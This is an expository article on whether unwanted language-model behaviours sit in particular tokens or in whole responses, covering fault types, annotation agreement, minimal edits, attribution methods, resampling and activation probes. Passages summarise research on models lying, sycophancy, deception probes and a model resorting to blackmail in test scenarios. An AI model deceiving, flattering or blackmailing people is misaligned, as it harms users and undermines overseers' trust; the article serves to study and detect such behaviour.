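# Whether unwanted model behaviours sit in particular words or in whole responses

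## Tokens, responses and five places a fault can lie

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce unwanted text, including insults, flattery, false statements, dangerous instructions and insecure code. Some of these faults lie in particular words that a reader could mark. Others lie in the reply as a whole, or in how well it fits the question, and can't be traced to particular words. Developers need to distinguish these kinds of fault because they train and supervise models on pieces of text and have to choose how large the pieces are.

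The smallest piece is the token. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a help page for customers, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English it averages about three-quarters of a word, so a reply of 300 words runs to some 400 tokens. The model writes them one at a time. Call the prompt x, the response y and its t-th token yₜ. Then, in the standard notation that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *SentGuard*,

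yₜ ~ p( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),  t = 1, …, T.

The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and samples the next token from those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it samples an end marker or the response reaches its maximum length. It never revises earlier tokens. Each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so an error early in a response can cause problems many lines later.

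People mostly judge whole responses. A response-level label is one verdict on the entire text, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or "better than this other response", and many of the tools built around language models learn from such labels. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a quality score, which developers then train the language model to raise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual training objective for pairs in which an annotator preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻: minimise −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where x is the prompt, R is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between two whole-response scores, so it carries no information about which words led to the preference. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of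 thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), so it needs labels for steps. An output filter estimates whether a response is harmful, so that the application can withhold it or cut it off.

### Five kinds of fault

Let F be a score for how bad a response is, and call the response faulty when F exceeds a threshold θ. The five kinds of fault differ in what F depends on.

A word-level fault can be identified from the words alone, whatever surrounds them, as with a slur in a reply about bus times. Formally, F(y) = maxₜ w(yₜ), where w scores each token in isolation, so the response is as bad as its worst token. If a word takes several tokens, w has to score short groups of tokens instead. Fewer faults are word-level than one might expect, because whether a word is harmful can depend on its context. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on an output filter, describes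 false alarms on "coke" meaning the drink and on "kill the lights".

A span-level fault is also located in particular words, but those words are a fault only in context. "Leave it on overnight" is good advice about a slow cooker but deadly advice about a charcoal grill in a bedroom. Here F(x, y) = maxₜ s(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). F is still a maximum over tokens, but each token's score now depends on the prompt and the earlier text.

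A spread fault builds up over many tokens, none of them bad enough to single out. For example, a reply to a beginner can be condescending because it is sprinkled with "simply", "obviously" and "as anyone can see", even though no single phrase would draw a complaint. The score is a sum of small terms, F(x, y) = Σₜ cₜ, where every cₜ is far below θ but the total is above it.

Maximum and sum have a precedent in multiple instance learning, an older branch of machine learning that deals with labelled groups of items. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, contrasts a "standard assumption", under which one positive item makes the whole group positive, with a "collective assumption", under which several items have to interact or accumulate. Under a maximum, if a response is labelled "not toxic", we can conclude that every token is harmless, but if it is labelled "toxic", we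 know only that at least one token is bad. Under a sum, we can't conclude from a "not toxic" label that any particular token is harmless.

Where a fault lies also determines which detector will work. Suppose one 400-token reply contains a slur that scores 1 while its other tokens score 0, and a second reply is condescending throughout, with every token scoring 0.01. The maximum token score is 100 times higher for the reply with the slur, but the mean is four times higher for the condescending reply, because the slur's score is averaged with 399 zeros.

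It is hard to tell from labels alone how common spread faults are. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) use a test set of 1,000 social-media posts, all judged toxic as wholes. Three to five crowdworkers per post had marked the toxic characters, and in 48.6% of the posts no stretch of text was marked by a majority. Some of those posts are presumably toxic in tone throughout. In others, the annotators may have agreed that there was a toxic passage but disagreed about where it began.

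A relational fault lies in the relation between the response and something outside it. "Yes, that's right" is a good answer to someone who says seven eights are 56 but a bad one if they say 54. Lenin and colleagues likewise note that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" does harm depends on the request. F needs a third argument, z, to represent the facts of the world or the model's own belief. The fault is relational when F(x, y, z) ≠ F(x′, y, z′) for the same y.

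The last kind is an omission, such as a packing list for a trip abroad that leaves out the passport. Let R(x) be the set of things that a good response to x must contain, and let h(r, y) be 1 if y contains item r and 0 if it does not. Then F(x, y) is the maximum of 1 − h(r, y) over all r in R(x). Because this maximum is taken over requirements, not over tokens like the earlier ones, there is no t to report. Annotators who still have to mark omissions use workarounds. The grammar-correction data that Štulc and Drchal use mark a missing word with a span of zero length. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translation errors, annotators type the missing content into the translation and then highlight it. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) has a category, "misleading", for facts that are technically true but leave out something important, so the highlight falls on a true sentence.

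The kinds overlap. A fault can be both "span-level", which describes where it sits, and "relational", which describes what it depends on. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) includes a worked example in which "Lyon" is the erroneous token in an answer about the capital of France. The fault sits in that one word, but the word is wrong only in relation to the question and to geography. A reader who hadn't seen the question and didn't know the geography would have no reason to mark it.

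### What the response alone cannot reveal

Relational faults set a hard limit on any detector that reads only the response. Suppose each text in a collection has a twin, an identical copy, and one appears in a setting that makes it a fault while the other appears in a setting that makes it fine. Any function f of the response text, whether a word list, a neural network or a careful person who sees only the reply, gives both copies the same score, so it cannot tell which one is the fault.

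The usual measure of a detector is AUROC. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to diagnostic tests, describes it as the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. Ties count as half. Across the whole collection, the faulty texts and the sound texts are the same list, so their scores follow the same distribution. For two independent draws S and S′ from one distribution, P(S > S′) = P(S′ > S) by symmetry, so P(S > S′) + ½P(S = S′) = ½. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, the same as guessing. This holds for any f, so a larger classifier or more training data would not change the result.

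Real test sets mix twins with easier cases, which can hide the detector's failure on the twins. Suppose twins make up a share ρ of the faulty responses and the same share of the sound ones, and the detector sorts everything else perfectly. It does best when it ranks the twins between the other faulty responses and the other sound ones. Its only errors then come from comparing a faulty twin with a sound twin, and its AUROC is 1 − ρ²/2. With ρ = 0.3, the AUROC is 0.955, which looks excellent even though the detector cannot tell faulty from sound among 30% of the responses.

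*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) found this problem in fact-checking. Classifiers that were supposed to compare a claim with evidence could score well by exploiting quirks of the dataset. The paper's remedy was a symmetric test set, on which judging from the claim alone is no better than guessing at random, and the classifiers did worse on it. Likewise, a filter that looks only at the prompt cannot separate a safe reply from an unsafe reply to the same prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested a first version of their filter on such pairs, and it handled 13.9% of them correctly because it had learned to judge the prompt rather than the reply.

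When the response alone is not enough to identify a fault, a judge also needs the prompt, a reference for the facts, or, where the fault is a mismatch with what the model believes, some view of the model's internals. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a case in which two models give the same denial and only one of them is lying, so a judge could not identify the lie from the denial alone.

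### Seen, decided, repaired

The location of a fault can mean where a reader can see it, where the model became committed to it, or where an edit would remove it. These places can differ, as an invented example shows. A traveller in London writes that a flight to New York leaves at 18:00 and takes eight hours, and asks when a sister in New York should come to the airport. The assistant answers, "I'll work in London time. You leave at 18:00 and fly for eight hours, so you land at 2:00. Your sister should be there at 2:00." New York is five hours behind London, so the right answer is 21:00.

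A reader sees the fault in the last sentence, after two true ones, but the model was committed to it earlier. Suppose someone had the model finish the reply a hundred times from the prompt alone and got ten wrong hours, then did the same from the end of the first sentence and got eighty. That would show that the error began with the harmless remark about London time. The neatest repair is to add "which is 21:00 in New York" to the second sentence and have the model write the third again. Overwriting the final figure would also produce the right hour, but the reply would then contradict itself. Rewriting the first sentence would probably work as well, so a fault that shows in one place may be repairable in several.

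Researchers often sample continuations to find where a response becomes committed to an outcome. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a joke that turns toxic. The expected toxicity stays near 0 for most of the text, reaches 0.1, then jumps to 0.7, which marks the turning point, and ends at 1. In mathematical reasoning, *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for single tokens after which the chance of a correct answer falls sharply. That chance may still be above zero after the fall, so commitment is a matter of degree.

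A model's behaviour is sometimes decided before any word that reveals it appears. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described Claude writing a rhyme for "grab it". The concept "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the line that ended in that word, and when the researchers suppressed the concept, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Many other reports of early decisions rely on a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, rather than on an intervention like this one. A successful reading is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may show only that the word is about to come out. In the experiments of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion,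 and reached 0.857 one token before. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues read a model's decision to call an external tool from its activations, in some cases before it had written any reasoning, and then pushed the activations the other way. The behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, so any general statement about early decisions is risky.

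Repair has a formal definition too. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failed chain of reasoning as the earliest step for which some replacement, followed by fresh sampling of everything after it, could recover the right outcome. Because any replacement counts, the definition tends to favour early steps. A sufficiently helpful first step could rescue many failures, including those where the original first step was not at fault.

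The difference between the three places is clearest in long tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating models. In the larger of their two collections, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run and surfaced a further 67% of the run later. Restarting from just before the error would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the trouble lay in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that the restart would have replayed. An AI annotator made these judgements, and nobody re-ran the tasks to check the claims about repair. The gap between origin and symptom is large enough to remain even if many of the annotations are wrong, but the count of 35 is less certain.

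Something similar holds inside the network. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers where a tracing method located a fact with the layers where an edit changed it. Once the edited layer was known, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

### Why the unit of text matters

When a reward model gives a 400-token reply a single score, the score doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it. This is known as the credit assignment problem. If the only fault is a one-token slur, applying the same penalty to every token also penalises 399 harmless ones. Scoring each token separately solves that problem but doesn't help with the packing list, which has no faulty token to penalise.

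People who supervise reasoning steps face another form of this choice. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how likely it is to lead to a right answer. The step "I'll work in London time" would count as correct but get a low score for leading to a right answer.

The unit a filter judges also determines when it can check the text. Yu and colleagues treat checking after every token and checking once at the end as the two extremes of one schedule, and they check at the ends of sentences. An early check has little text to judge. Lenin and colleagues point out that "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" may open a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A late check comes after the user has read the text, unless the application holds back the whole response. No early check can establish that a response omits something, because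 the missing item might still appear in the final sentence.

Lenin and colleagues train their filter by marking an onset, the first character of the earliest span that makes a response unsafe. They label every token before the onset safe and every token from it onward unsafe, which turns one response-level label into hundreds of token labels. This conversion is sound when the harm has a beginning, as a procedure for making a poison does. In a spread fault, the onset could only be the point where the running total crosses the threshold θ, and it would move if θ changed.

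## Finding the place by annotation, editing and attribution

A developer who wants to label every token after a certain character as unsafe has to know where the harm begins. Researchers look for such places in four main ways. They ask people to mark the text, search for the smallest edit that removes the fault, calculate how much each part contributes to the fault, or have the model rewrite the rest of the response from different points. Any of these methods can fail to find the place, and some identify one even when the fault has no specific location.

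### Marking spans and measuring agreement

In span annotation, people read a response and highlight the parts they object to. One person's highlights show only where that person saw a fault, so researchers give the same text to several people and measure how well they agree.

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 responses and each calls 10 of them toxic. They agree on 5 toxic responses and 85 harmless ones, which is 90% agreement. But two people who handed out their ten "toxic" labels at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

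κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. If both annotators had called half the responses toxic, the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.8. Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for larger groups, with pₒ as the average share of annotator pairs who agree.

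*SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for estimating how uncertain individual spans are. It reports that people judged 2,000 highlighted spans as correct or incorrect and agreed with a program on 89.4% of them. Kappa was 0.618, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

Kappa requires a fixed list of items that every annotator judges. *SpanUQ* had one because its annotators received ready-made spans. When annotators choose their own spans, there is no such list, so researchers usually measure overlap instead. If A and B are the sets of words or characters that two people marked, the F1 score is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|). Suppose one person marks "leave it on overnight" and another marks only "overnight". Counted in words, F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4, although both people mean the same fault. A looser version, which counts two spans as a match if they share at least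 one character, would give 1.

Agreement can be low even on the loose measure. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared people who had marked errors in the same translations. The loose F1 was 0.51 and the character-level F1 was 0.43, so about half of the errors one person marked had no counterpart in another's marking. When the spans also had to match in severity, F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. It was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward phrasing and 0.08 for inconsistency, though rare categories tended to score lower regardless of type. Omissions scored 0.36, which is surprisingly high for an error with no word to mark, probably because annotators can check the source text to see what is missing.

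Some researchers keep annotators' disagreement as data. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to find invented facts in model answers. The organisers supply a "soft" label for text that at least one annotator marked and a "hard" label for text that more than half marked. A fault with a long soft span and no hard span may have no clear boundaries in the text.

### The smallest edit that changes the verdict

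Another approach is to change the response until a judge no longer finds it faulty. Let f be the judge, which may be a person or a classifier, and let d measure the distance between two texts. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define the minimal edit of x as

x* = arg min d(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Someone tries different edits to the response and runs the judge again on each edited version. Among the versions whose label changes, they keep the one closest to the original. The words that differ between the two are the candidate location of the behaviour.

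Kalyvas and colleagues had ten language models label a text, edit it so that their own label would change, and then label the edited version. With film reviews, swapping a few emotive words was often enough. When the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, the edits often had to change the people, actions or relations described. This fits the distinction between kinds of fault, because whether one sentence follows from another depends on how the two relate.

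A failure to find a small edit may be due to the limits of the model doing the editing. In the same experiments, the share of edits that flipped the label rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that on a dataset about income, 97% of edits worked when models could change any amount, but only 36% worked when models had to change as little as possible. Making the edits look sensible doesn't solve this. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models name the key evidence before editing, the edits fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, but fewer edits flipped the label.

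The reward model can also be at fault. *DynaCF* (2026) tests reward models by changing the formatting, length or tone of a preferred response while keeping its content. If the reward model then scores the rejected response higher, the edit has exposed a shortcut in the reward model, not a fault in the text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, to add or remove one property of a response. Two models then score how well the edit preserved the rest of the text, but one of them is GPT-5-mini, which is therefore scoring its own edits.

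Even with a perfect editor and judge, a small edit that flips the label doesn't prove that the fault is local. Suppose a reply has ten condescending phrases that each add 0.11 to its score, and the threshold θ is 1. Deleting any one phrase lowers the total from 1.1 to 0.99 and flips the label, so ten different edits work equally well and none of them identifies a single location for the fault. An editor should therefore check whether edits of the same size elsewhere also flip the label, and how far below the threshold the score falls.

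### Dividing the blame among phrases

Attribution gives every part of a text a number. The simplest method, deletion, removes one part, scores the text again, and credits that part with the drop in score. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses deletion as a baseline for more elaborate methods. Deletion fails when a text has more than one fault. Suppose a passenger who has missed a bus gets a reply containing "you fool", "you clown" and "learn to read a timetable". A toxicity judge scores these phrases 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and gives the reply its highest phrase score, 0.9. Deleting any one phrase leaves the reply's score at 0.9, so deletion credits each phrase with zero.

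Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of parts. Let N be the set of n parts, and let v(S) be the score when only the parts in S are present. The share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S ⊆ N that leave out i.

The same number comes from adding the parts in every possible order, noting how much each one raises the score when it arrives, and averaging. Three phrases have six orders:

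| Order of arrival | "you fool" | "you clown" | "learn to read a timetable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| fool, clown, timetable | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| fool, timetable, clown | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| clown, fool, timetable | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| clown, timetable, fool | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| timetable, fool, clown | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| timetable, clown, fool | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.1** |

The shares add up to 0.9, the score of the whole reply. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, an absent part must get nothing, and a part's share must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination. Calculating the shares exactly requires scoring every combination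 of parts, and twenty phrases have more than a million, so researchers usually score only a sample.

Integrated gradients are much cheaper but require access to the inside of the judge, where words are lists of numbers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline x′, which for text can be all zeros, and move in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way they add up how sensitive the output F is to each number xᵢ:

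IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

A word's share is the sum of the results for its numbers, and all the shares add up to F(x) − F(x′). The sensitivity at x alone is not enough, because it can be zero even when the change in input has changed the output. If F(x) = min(x, 1), moving from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the sensitivity at 2 is zero because the curve is flat there.

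Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree about the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is added, and each input comes second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Likewise, if a chemical's name and a quantity are dangerous only together, there may be no fact about which of them contains the fault.

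The results of attribution also depend on the kind of fault. If a spread fault is a sum of small terms, each token's Shapley value is its own term, and the flat profile correctly suggests that the fault has no single place. With an omission, such as the packing list without a passport, removing items leaves the text just as faulty, so the score never changes and every item gets a share of zero.

### Choosing what to explain

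The attribution methods described so far explain a judge's score for the response. Researchers also use attribution to find which parts of a prompt led to a response, and in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace unwanted responses back to phrases in the training data. These methods need a number to explain, so researchers who want to explain a text must first turn it into one. One option that Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider is the average log-probability of the original response's tokens. Others measure how similar in meaning a new response is to the original.

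Suppose a prompt asks for career advice and ends "You are a woman." The 40-token reply recommends nursing. If replacing "woman" with a neutral word lowers the log-probability of the token "nursing" by 4 and doesn't change the log-probabilities of the other 39, the average log-probability per token falls by only 0.1. Explaining "nursing" alone would reveal the influence of gender, but explaining the opening token "I" would not. A measure based on meaning has the separate advantage of not treating a paraphrase as a new response.

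Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, tested attribution methods on 240 instructions that ended in "You are a woman" or "You are a man". Their method, ConceptX, which compares meanings, ranked the gender word among the two most important words in over half the cases. TokenSHAP, an earlier method, did so in under 10%. Part of that gap may arise because ConceptX ranks only content words, so the gender word is ranked against fewer words. A comparison between two versions of ConceptX is cleaner. The gender word came first nearly twice as often when the target was the concept "woman" or "man" as when it was the original response.

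A narrower target did not always help. Amara and colleagues removed the top-ranked word from prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The attacks still succeeded 31.5% of the time when the ranking targeted the concept "harmful", compared with 28.1% when it targeted the whole response. Ignoring function words is also a drawback, since "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. In one sentiment test, TokenSHAP found more influential words than any version of ConceptX. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that different targets sometimes yield similar explanations. The choice of target probably matters most when the behaviour takes up a small part of the response.

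### Writing the rest again

Resampling looks for the point where the model became committed to an outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, apply it to the sentences of a chain of thought. They keep the text up to a given sentence and have the model continue 100 times. Then they cut that sentence, have the model write a different one in its place, and let it continue another 100 times. If p is the distribution of final answers without the sentence and q the distribution with it, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

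D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ], summed over the possible answers a.

The remark about London time in the flight example raised the share of wrong hours from 10% to 80%, which gives a divergence of 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.15. A sentence that raised the share from 10% to 12% would give a divergence of about 0.002.

The replacement has to differ in meaning from the original. If the model writes "I'll use London time", the comparison is uninformative, so Bogdan and colleagues discard replacements that are too similar. They also compare resampling with an older shortcut, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. The shortcut underestimates the effect of an early sentence when that effect depends on a later step the model hasn't yet written.

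An idea removed from a model's text can return a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resample until it stops reappearing, and use the number of attempts to measure its resilience. In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, they also found that handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the blackmail rate, while sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point reduced it by up to 100%. A researcher who tried only handwritten edits could conclude that a sentence was unimportant when the edit had little effect only because it didn't fit the surrounding text.

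Small effects are hard to detect. With 100 continuations, the standard error of a share near one half is 5 percentage points, so an influence that adds one point per sentence would go unnoticed at any single sentence. Macar and colleagues tracked the answers across whole chains of thought and did observe influences that build up gradually like this. The method also takes a lot of computation. The chains in Bogdan and colleagues' main experiment averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so 100 continuations from every sentence would take about 30 million tokens per chain.

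### A test with human feedback

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) combined annotation with editing and trained a model on the results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators read the answers in pairs, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. Across 277 responses they marked 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones. Annotating each pair this way took 455 seconds, 9% more than the 419 seconds needed just to choose the better answer.

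All four annotators labelled the same 100 items. Fleiss' kappa for which response was better was 0.47. If the first and second responses were preferred about equally often, this means that two annotators agreed nearly three-quarters of the time. Agreement on exact spans and the reasons for them was negligible.

CH-Wang and colleagues don't take this as active disagreement. Nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything, so one person might skip a fault that they would readily accept if someone else pointed it out. The annotators were told to imagine directing another person's attention to what they liked or disliked, which supports this reading. *SpanUQ* also offers some support, because people who only had to judge spans that were already marked agreed fairly well with the program's verdicts, at least on factual accuracy.

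Another explanation is that many of the faults have no fixed boundary. The list of reasons included "too wordy", "too one-sided" and a lack of depth, none of which has an obvious first or last word. The highlights were also long, at roughly 80 words each and about 115,000 in total, so two people could easily object to the same paragraph but start or end their highlights at different words. Both explanations are probably right for some of the faults. Showing annotators each other's highlights would help separate them. If they accepted the highlights unchanged, the original annotators had just been selective about what to mark, whereas if they agreed with the complaint but kept changing where the highlight started or ended, the disagreement came from unclear boundaries.

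The opposite pattern also occurs. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three copy-editors mark generic, low-quality writing. In news articles, 64% to 80% of highlighted spans overlapped with another editor's, but kappa for whether a whole text was "slop" ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Shaib and colleagues attribute the poor kappa to the low share of texts labelled slop, but that share averaged 36%, which is too close to half to explain much, and a measure less sensitive to rare labels reached only 0.21. The overlap figures are not corrected for chance, and people who highlight a lot of text will overlap anyway. The editors had also discussed their marking strategy beforehand, which probably helped them agree on spans.

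For training, CH-Wang and colleagues had the same Llama model rewrite each response in steps, fixing one disliked span at a time. They then trained copies of the model on different kinds of pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse response. Human judges compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an AI judge compared answers to 138. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess:

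| Training pairs | Number | Elo (human judges) | Elo (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sampled responses, ranked by annotators | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to the same number | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Stepwise edits scored 169 points above ordinary preference pairs, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. They scored 22 points above full rewrites, or about 53%, and that lead isn't statistically significant. With equal numbers of pairs, stepwise edits were slightly ahead with human judges and slightly behind with the AI judge. Breaking the improvement into local steps therefore added little, and most of the gain seems to have come from having a better response to learn from. The experiment doesn't show how much the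 highlights contributed, because the full rewrites used them too and no group of annotators gave the same criticisms without marking where they applied.

### Evidence that a fault is local

The case for a local fault is strong when annotation, editing and attribution all identify the same stretch of text, as they would for a single slur in a reply about bus times. Annotators working separately should mark overlapping stretches more often than by chance. Editing the stretch should remove the fault for a judge who also sees the prompt, while edits of the same size elsewhere should not. The stretch's share of the attribution should also be much larger than its share of the text's length.

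Kalyvas and colleagues measure part of this as the fraction of edits that fall inside the evidence people marked. This measure also needs a comparison with chance, because if the annotators highlighted 40% of a text, edits spread evenly over it would score 0.4.

Resampling may point to a different place, because a model can become committed to an error before the error is visible, as in the flight example. A reader may still be able to locate the fault in particular words.

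Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they rely on the same judge. If a toxicity classifier wrongly flags "kill the lights" because of the word "kill", the smallest edit that removes the flag will change that word, and attribution will assign it most of the score. Both results would come from the same mistake. Human annotators can check for this if they mark the text before seeing the classifier's output.

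## What detectors reading a model's internal states show

Annotators and toxicity classifiers judge a response by its text. Researchers who run a model themselves can also train a probe on its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. A probe can score every token separately, and the scores contain evidence about where a fault is. They are easy to misread, though, because the activations at one token also carry information about the text before it.

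### From token scores to a verdict on the text

At each layer of its network, a model represents the t-th token as a list of numbers, hₜ. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe multiplies every entry by a weight and adds up the results:

sₜ = w · hₜ + b.

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and a higher sₜ means stronger signs of the behaviour. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers usually find in one of two ways. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until they separate examples with the behaviour from examples without it as well as possible. The difference-of-means method calculates the weights directly, by subtracting the average activation of the examples without the behaviour from the average activation of those with it.

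To judge a whole text, researchers also need a pooling rule, which combines the T token scores into one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared the first five rules below, plus a variant that weights each token by its own score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) added the sixth, MultiMax.

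| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/T) Σₜ sₜ |
| Maximum | maxₜ sₜ |
| Last token | sₜ at t = T |
| Attention-weighted | Σₜ aₜ sₜ, with aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ) |
| Maximum of rolling means | maxₜ (sₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + sₜ) / k |
| MultiMax | Σₘ maxₜ (vₘ · uₜ) |

In the attention-weighted rule, q is a second list of learned weights that determines how much each token counts. The rolling means are averages over k neighbouring tokens. For MultiMax, a small neural network first turns hₜ into a new list, uₜ. Each of several learned directions v₁, v₂, … then contributes its highest score anywhere in the text, so different directions can draw on different tokens.

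Comparing pooling rules tests where a fault sits, because the maximum token score is more sensitive to a single bad token and the mean is more sensitive to a fault spread across the reply. Noise in the scores affects how clear the result is. If a reply has 100 tokens whose scores are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the highest score is typically about 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.43.

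If one token's score rises by 6, as it might for a slur, the mean rises by 0.06, or 0.6 of its standard deviations, and a detector based on the mean would have an AUROC of about 0.66. The maximum rises from about 2.5 to about 6, for an AUROC above 0.99. If every token's score rises by 0.3 instead, as in a reply that is condescending throughout, the mean rises by 3 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.98. The maximum also rises by 0.3, but that is only about 0.7 of its standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.7. Rolling means suit the cases in between. If the scores of ten neighbouring tokens each rise by 2, the mean of the whole reply rises by 2 standard deviations, while the mean of those ten rises by more than 6 of its own standard deviations.

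If the maximum works better than the mean on real texts, this reasoning suggests that the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens, and if the mean works better, that it is spread out. However, real token scores aren't independent, and the probe's training can favour one rule over another.

### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for high-stakes situations, sycophancy and deception on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted directions by logistic regression and by difference of means, and pooled over the mean, the last token or, with logistic regression only, learned attention. They didn't test the maximum. These are the AUROCs on kinds of text that the probes had not met in training:

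| Probe | High-stakes conversations | Sycophantic maths replies | AI Liar | Role-play lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.687 | **0.879** | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.737 | 0.802 | **0.992** | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.686 | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, mean | **0.774** | 0.825 | 0.974 | **0.706** |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.755 | 0.861 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

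A conversation is high-stakes if the model's answers could have serious consequences, as with medical advice. High stakes are a property of the situation, not a fault in the model, but they are a good example of evidence spread over a text. The three probes that used every token did best, with a top score of 0.774 against 0.687 for the better last-token probe. McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, where the attention, mean and score-weighted probes scored highest and the last-token probe did consistently badly. The maximum and rolling-mean probes came close only on one set of medical texts, perhaps because particular words reveal the stakes there.

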